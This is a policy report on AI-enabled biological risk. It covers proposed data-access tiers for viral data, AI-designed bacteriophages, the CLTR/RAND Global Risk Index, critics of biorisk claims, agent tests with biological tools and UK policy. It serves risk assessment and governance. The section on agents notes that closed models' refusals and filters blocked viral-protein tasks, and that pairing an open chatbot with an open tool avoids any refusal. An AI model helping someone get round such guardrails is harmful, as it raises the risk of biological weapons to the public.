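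They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes the safety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
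| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Dangerous traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from potential pandemic families worse than their known forms | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to the data and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY already works this way with patient records in England, but the existing examples do not involve training large AI models. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants.

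The evidence supports the lower levels better than the upper ones. Most of it concerns genetic sequences, whereas the strictest controls apply to functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model would learn the most about dangerous traits from functional data, because cells and bodies are too complicated to predict these traits from genes alone. They concede that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise in this way. BDL-1 is also fairly broad, since it covers new sequences of any virus that infects animals or plants, including much ordinary virology, although its controls are light.

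More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general principle of data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, and supporters often mention this endorsement. The researchers took part in a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for their own work. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework, but their support doesn't extend to these five levels.

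### Objections to the data proposal

Controls on viral data could slow the research that protects people from epidemics, so Bloomfield and colleagues would keep most data open and make the rest available to legitimate scientists. They want guaranteed deadlines for decisions, appeals to a neutral body, and public money for secure computing so that small laboratories can comply. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They add that if the most sensitive data were secure, developers could release more models openly, because the models would be hard to retrain for harm.

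Pannu told Congress that scientists already accept similar limits on genetic and health records to protect privacy. But Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that researchers find it hard or impossible to appeal. The exemption for outbreaks would have to work within days, before anyone knows how significant the outbreak will be.

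Excluding large parts of a model's training data could also make it worse at useful tasks, not just dangerous ones. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observe in their 2025 report on AI and biology that the most competitive AI models start from enormous volumes of general data.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that much viral data is already public and can't be recalled, so they would govern only newly created data. How much this would help depends on how much more future data will reveal. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' chapter on data, reports that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so new data could reveal a lot. But anyone can still retrain an open model on existing sequences, so the proposal would slow further progress towards dangerous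 abilities without reducing the abilities models have today.

The hardest objection to answer is that data cross borders in seconds. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none gains from the spread of these abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for shared rules on data. In the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Pannu and Bloomfield say that laboratories in the United States generate most of the data in the high tiers. American rules could therefore have some effect on their own, at least for a while. The appeal to common interest is a weaker argument, because a government that suspects its rivals of weapons research may want the data for itself.

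### What Pannu said about chatbots

In its February article, Axios paraphrased Pannu as saying that the concern was not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The remark was part of an explanation of the data proposal, which is about models that learn from DNA and other biological data. It doesn't show that Pannu or CHS has stopped worrying about chatbots.

Two months earlier, Pannu had warned Congress in testimony about both risks that Sandbrink distinguishes, that chatbots could enable more attackers and that biological AI tools could make attacks worse. Pannu called the risks of biological AI tools "relatively neglected" because CAISI was already testing chatbots with the companies that make them, while nobody was doing the same for the specialised tools.

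The center has expressed similar priorities to US standards bodies. It commented in September 2024 and March 2025 on draft federal guidance about the misuse of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. In separate comments on chemical and biological models, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) urged the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to concentrate on pandemic-scale harms, and said most of these models need no safety measures. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote the center's director, Tom Inglesby, as saying in September 2026 that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

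### AI-designed viruses

CHS's second priority harm depends on AI being able to help design pathogens. There was good reason to doubt this in March 2025, when the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that no available AI tool could design a new virus.

Six months later a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute released the results of the experiment with bacterial viruses that Teran's winter survey described. *Science* published them in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers used two genome models to generate thousands of candidates, then chose which to build. They managed to assemble 285, of which 16, or about one in 18, worked. Some were better at killing bacteria than a natural virus of the same kind, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant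 to the natural virus.

The experiment shows that the National Academies' finding no longer describes what AI can do, though it doesn't prove the finding wrong about the tools of early 2025. Pannu and colleagues anticipated this change in 2024, writing that nobody knew whether AI-generated viral genomes would work and that the results would probably improve.

The relevance of this result to human disease is less clear. The new viruses infect only bacteria, so the team could safely make and test hundreds of designs, and most of them failed. The developers had also excluded viruses that infect people from the training data. The models' success with a kind of virus they were trained on fits the argument for data controls, but nobody ran the comparison needed to prove that argument.

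Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in bioengineering, thinks people worry too much about wholly new viruses. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that AI cannot invent one from nothing and that the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. But Kaelber thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. CHS counts known viruses in its first harm and new variants in its second, so Kaelber's doubt applies to only a small part of its list. They differ more over what to do first. Kaelber starts with defence against outbreaks, while CHS's work on AI gives more space to prevention, although Pannu also asked for public investment in AI for early detection, treatments and vaccines.

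Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, also of Johns Hopkins, responded to the experiment in the same issue of *Science* by calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, according to Xinhua. But Pannu and colleagues had warned in 2024 that screening is not enough on its own, because someone in a country without screening rules could use a published design.

The White House's policy on high-risk biology sets up an interagency group to monitor the field but so far does not ban funding for research that uses AI, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

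## Why does the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrate on specialised biological tools?

CLTR concentrates on biological AI tools largely because others were already working on chatbots. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues point out that efforts had begun to deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They expected specialist tools to need different safeguards. Pannu later gave Congress a similar reason, calling the risks of these tools relatively neglected.

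### From intention to release

The focus goes back to a 2023 report by Cassidy Nelson, who leads CLTR's biosecurity work, and Sophie Rose. They divided the development of a biological weapon into stages, from first malicious intention to deliberate release, and asked how AI tools might help at each one. Nelson and Rose explain in *Report launch* that they wanted to be more specific about where AI adds to the risk. Others could then look for points where a safeguard might interrupt an attack.

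An attacker has to get through every stage, so help with one stage may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 1 in 2 chance of producing a workable design and then a 1 in 100 chance of turning it into a weapon. The chance of doing both is 1 in 200. A perfect design tool would raise that only to 1 in 100, whereas help in the laboratory could raise it further. Nelson and Rose warned that people might either overstate the threat or fail to recognise it.

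Their analysis covered AI tools generally, but especially those with specialised abilities in the life sciences. They sorted these tools by what they could do, how mature they were and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. But CLTR has not dismissed the risks from chatbots. Nelson signed NTI's 2025 statement, which also warned about AI agents.

The press article *Bio hazards* reports that Nelson is particularly concerned about people who already have some expertise. That concern fits the Centre's focus on specialised tools, which beginners struggle to use.

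### Reviews before regulation

Smith and colleagues wrote their policy paper before Britain's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They asked the government to review the risks of biological AI tools regularly, drawing on scientific literature and expert advice. They also wanted public money for research on guardrails, such as making tools refuse to produce harmful sequences or limiting some functions to approved users. They wanted the science ministry to write guidelines for developers, which would be voluntary at first.

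They preferred reviews because they did not think the tests used on frontier models were yet practical for biological AI tools. Someone testing a chatbot can ask for dangerous advice and have an expert read the answer. A biological AI tool may return a sequence or a score, and an expert often cannot tell by reading it whether the design would work. Making the design would show whether it works but could be dangerous, as Pannu and colleagues noted.

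Biological tools also have many more developers to deal with. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, while many research groups in several countries build biological tools. Regulators often decide which chatbots need scrutiny by the amount of computing power used to train them. Nobody knows how closely computing power tracks the risk from biological tools.

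Smith and colleagues thought a law would be premature because nobody yet understood the risks or the possible guardrails well enough to decide what it should cover. Many scientists use these tools for good purposes, and a badly written law would hinder them. The reviews and research were meant to supply the missing knowledge.

The voluntary guidelines are the weakest part of this plan. GovAI expects self-regulation to work less well among many scattered developers than among a few large companies, and a university laboratory abroad would have little reason to follow British guidance.

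### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe published the kind of review that Smith and colleagues had wanted from the government. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, describes how the team searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment planning, and found 1,131. The team then chose 57 of the most advanced for a full assessment. They scored each tool on how relevant its capabilities were to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, and combined the scores into a single rating.

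The team rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) Red, meaning they were of high concern and action was recommended. They rated 15 (26%) Amber, which calls for a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report. The commentary also cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards.

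A Red rating means that a tool has capabilities an attacker might want and is mature or available enough to deserve attention. It isn't evidence that anyone has misused the tool. It also doesn't measure uplift, because the team scored only the tools and did not compare people working with and without them. An attacker would still need the skills, materials and laboratory to use a design.

The 23% figure applies only to tools that the team picked because they were advanced, so it is weak evidence about biological AI in general. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, but nobody scored the tools outside the shortlist, some of which might also have been rated Red.

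Outsiders cannot check the individual ratings and have to trust the team's judgement. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which tools reached the final 57. This is a sensible precaution, since a public list of the most worrying tools could guide an attacker.

The Index will also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and they came from 24 countries. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Software will eventually search the web for new tools, and a language model will be used to process their technical descriptions and help prioritise them for expert review. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get more detail.

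RAND also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though it will not certify a tool as safe. This could help the many developers who lack the expertise to place their tools on a scale like NTI's. But the first screening will rely on what developers write about their tools, so it could miss an ability that they have not noticed or described.

### Critics who saw no immediate risk

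In December 2024, before the Index came out, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. It concluded that neither the chatbots nor the biological AI tools of the time posed an immediate risk. Four of the 13 authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which stand to gain from lighter rules, but the others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London.

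Peppin and colleagues examined four studies of chatbots. The earliest had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three did, and none showed statistically significant uplift, although Anthropic had reported a "minor" effect without publishing full details. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three. Peppin and colleagues also noted that information is useful mainly at an early stage, and that no study had connected a chatbot's answers to success in later stages.

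Their argument about biological AI tools relied heavily on AlphaFold's limitations. The structures it predicted had worked less well in drug-design software than structures found by experiment, and AlphaFold could not account for conditions such as acidity or temperature. This argument is weaker than the one about chatbots, because a tool that works poorly for drug design may still do a narrower task well, and AlphaFold's limits are weak evidence about tools built for other purposes.

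CLTR could accept much of the critique without changing its advice. Smith and colleagues had asked for reviews and research because the risks were poorly understood, and had advised against regulating yet. Peppin and colleagues also recommended studying the whole chain of steps in an attack and paying more attention to models made for biology, which is close to CLTR's approach. They took their description of the chain from a 2020 paper by Nelson and the philosopher Anders Sandberg.

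They differ more over what to do while the evidence is thin. Peppin and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop sounder theories and experiments rather than mandate tests of doubtful validity. The best argument for acting sooner is that open release is irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but people may have copied an open biological tool all over the world before researchers prove it is dangerous. This is a good reason for inexpensive precautions such as regular reviews, but a weaker one for strict controls, which would immediately burden legitimate scientists.

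The trial of novices on desk-based tasks has since weakened the conclusion about chatbots, but the trials of attack planning and laboratory work have not.

The low opinion of biological tools is also out of date, because researchers have now used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra (2026), a former White House science official, argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that this result is a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

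The critics' point about the later stages has held up better, because a skilled team still had to build and test those viruses. Sundaram, who studies biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, calls the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point" and cites the National Academies' finding that biological AI tools do not necessarily make that step easier.

### When a chatbot runs the tools

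Biological AI tools usually take expertise to operate, but an AI agent could remove that obstacle by running the tool for the user. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested this at RAND with agents based on seven leading chatbot models (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026).

They first asked the agents to choose a suitable tool. When the question described a function, such as designing a protein, many of the models scored about 80%. All of them did worse when they had to work out the function needed from a realistic scenario.

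Lee and colleagues then had the agents navigate the software of two biological AI tools, identify the information they needed and carry out simple operations. The agents could often do this, but most were inconsistent. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working without supervision. In its own tests, SecureBio similarly found that agents could use protein design tools, but not reliably.

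The researchers also gave some agents more biological detail, to imitate a more knowledgeable user. This did not reliably improve the results, so even an expert may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

The tasks were deliberately simple, and nobody compared novices who had an agent with novices who did not. The tests therefore show that agents can take the first steps with biological tools, but not how much uplift they give novices. Agents may become more reliable, since AI companies are trying to improve general skills such as data handling and unsupervised work.

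The closed models, which companies run on their own computers, often refused requests or filters blocked them, especially when a task involved viral proteins. A chatbot's guardrails can therefore offer some protection against misuse of a biological tool that has none. But an attacker could combine an open chatbot with an open biological tool, and then no company could refuse the requests.

This makes it harder to treat chatbots and biological AI tools as separate risks. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss dangers that arise when systems work together. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, raises a similar concern in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which considers how agents might reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools.

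The distinction between chatbots and specialised biological tools remains useful for choosing guardrails, because a company's chatbot and a university's downloadable model need different ones. It is less useful for estimating risk, because people can use the two together. CLTR's 2023 method lets an analyst consider what the combination could do at each stage. An index that scores biological tools one at a time could miss those combined capabilities.

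### What Britain has done

Britain is now considering the legislation that CLTR once thought premature. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report dated 14 July, said ministers would explore options for laws to reduce the risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities", among other things, and decide within a year whether to give legal force to the existing guidance on DNA synthesis screening. In August, *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), in the Singaporean newspaper Berita Harian, reported that a new law might require laboratories to screen customers and orders of synthetic genetic material. These were plans to consider legislation, and the government that published the July report has since left office.

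There is less evidence that the government has adopted the more modest measures Smith and colleagues requested. The AI Security Institute published a report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, and the government counts it among its work on AI and biology. But the government's July account of responsible innovation lists neither a regular review of specialised biological tools nor guidelines for their developers. The Index partly meets the need for a review, though CLTR and RAND Europe produced it themselves.

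The largest new commitment is to defence against outbreaks. On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent, non-profit laboratory with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more in computing, model credits, access and technical help. The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government won't learn from that work which biological AI tools are dangerous.

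CLTR's original reason for delaying a law is weaker now that the Index gives lawmakers a much better picture of the tools. They would still have to decide what the law should cover. A law limited to specialised tools could leave out the chatbot agents that operate them. The government's phrase "AI-enabled biological capabilities" is broad enough to include both.
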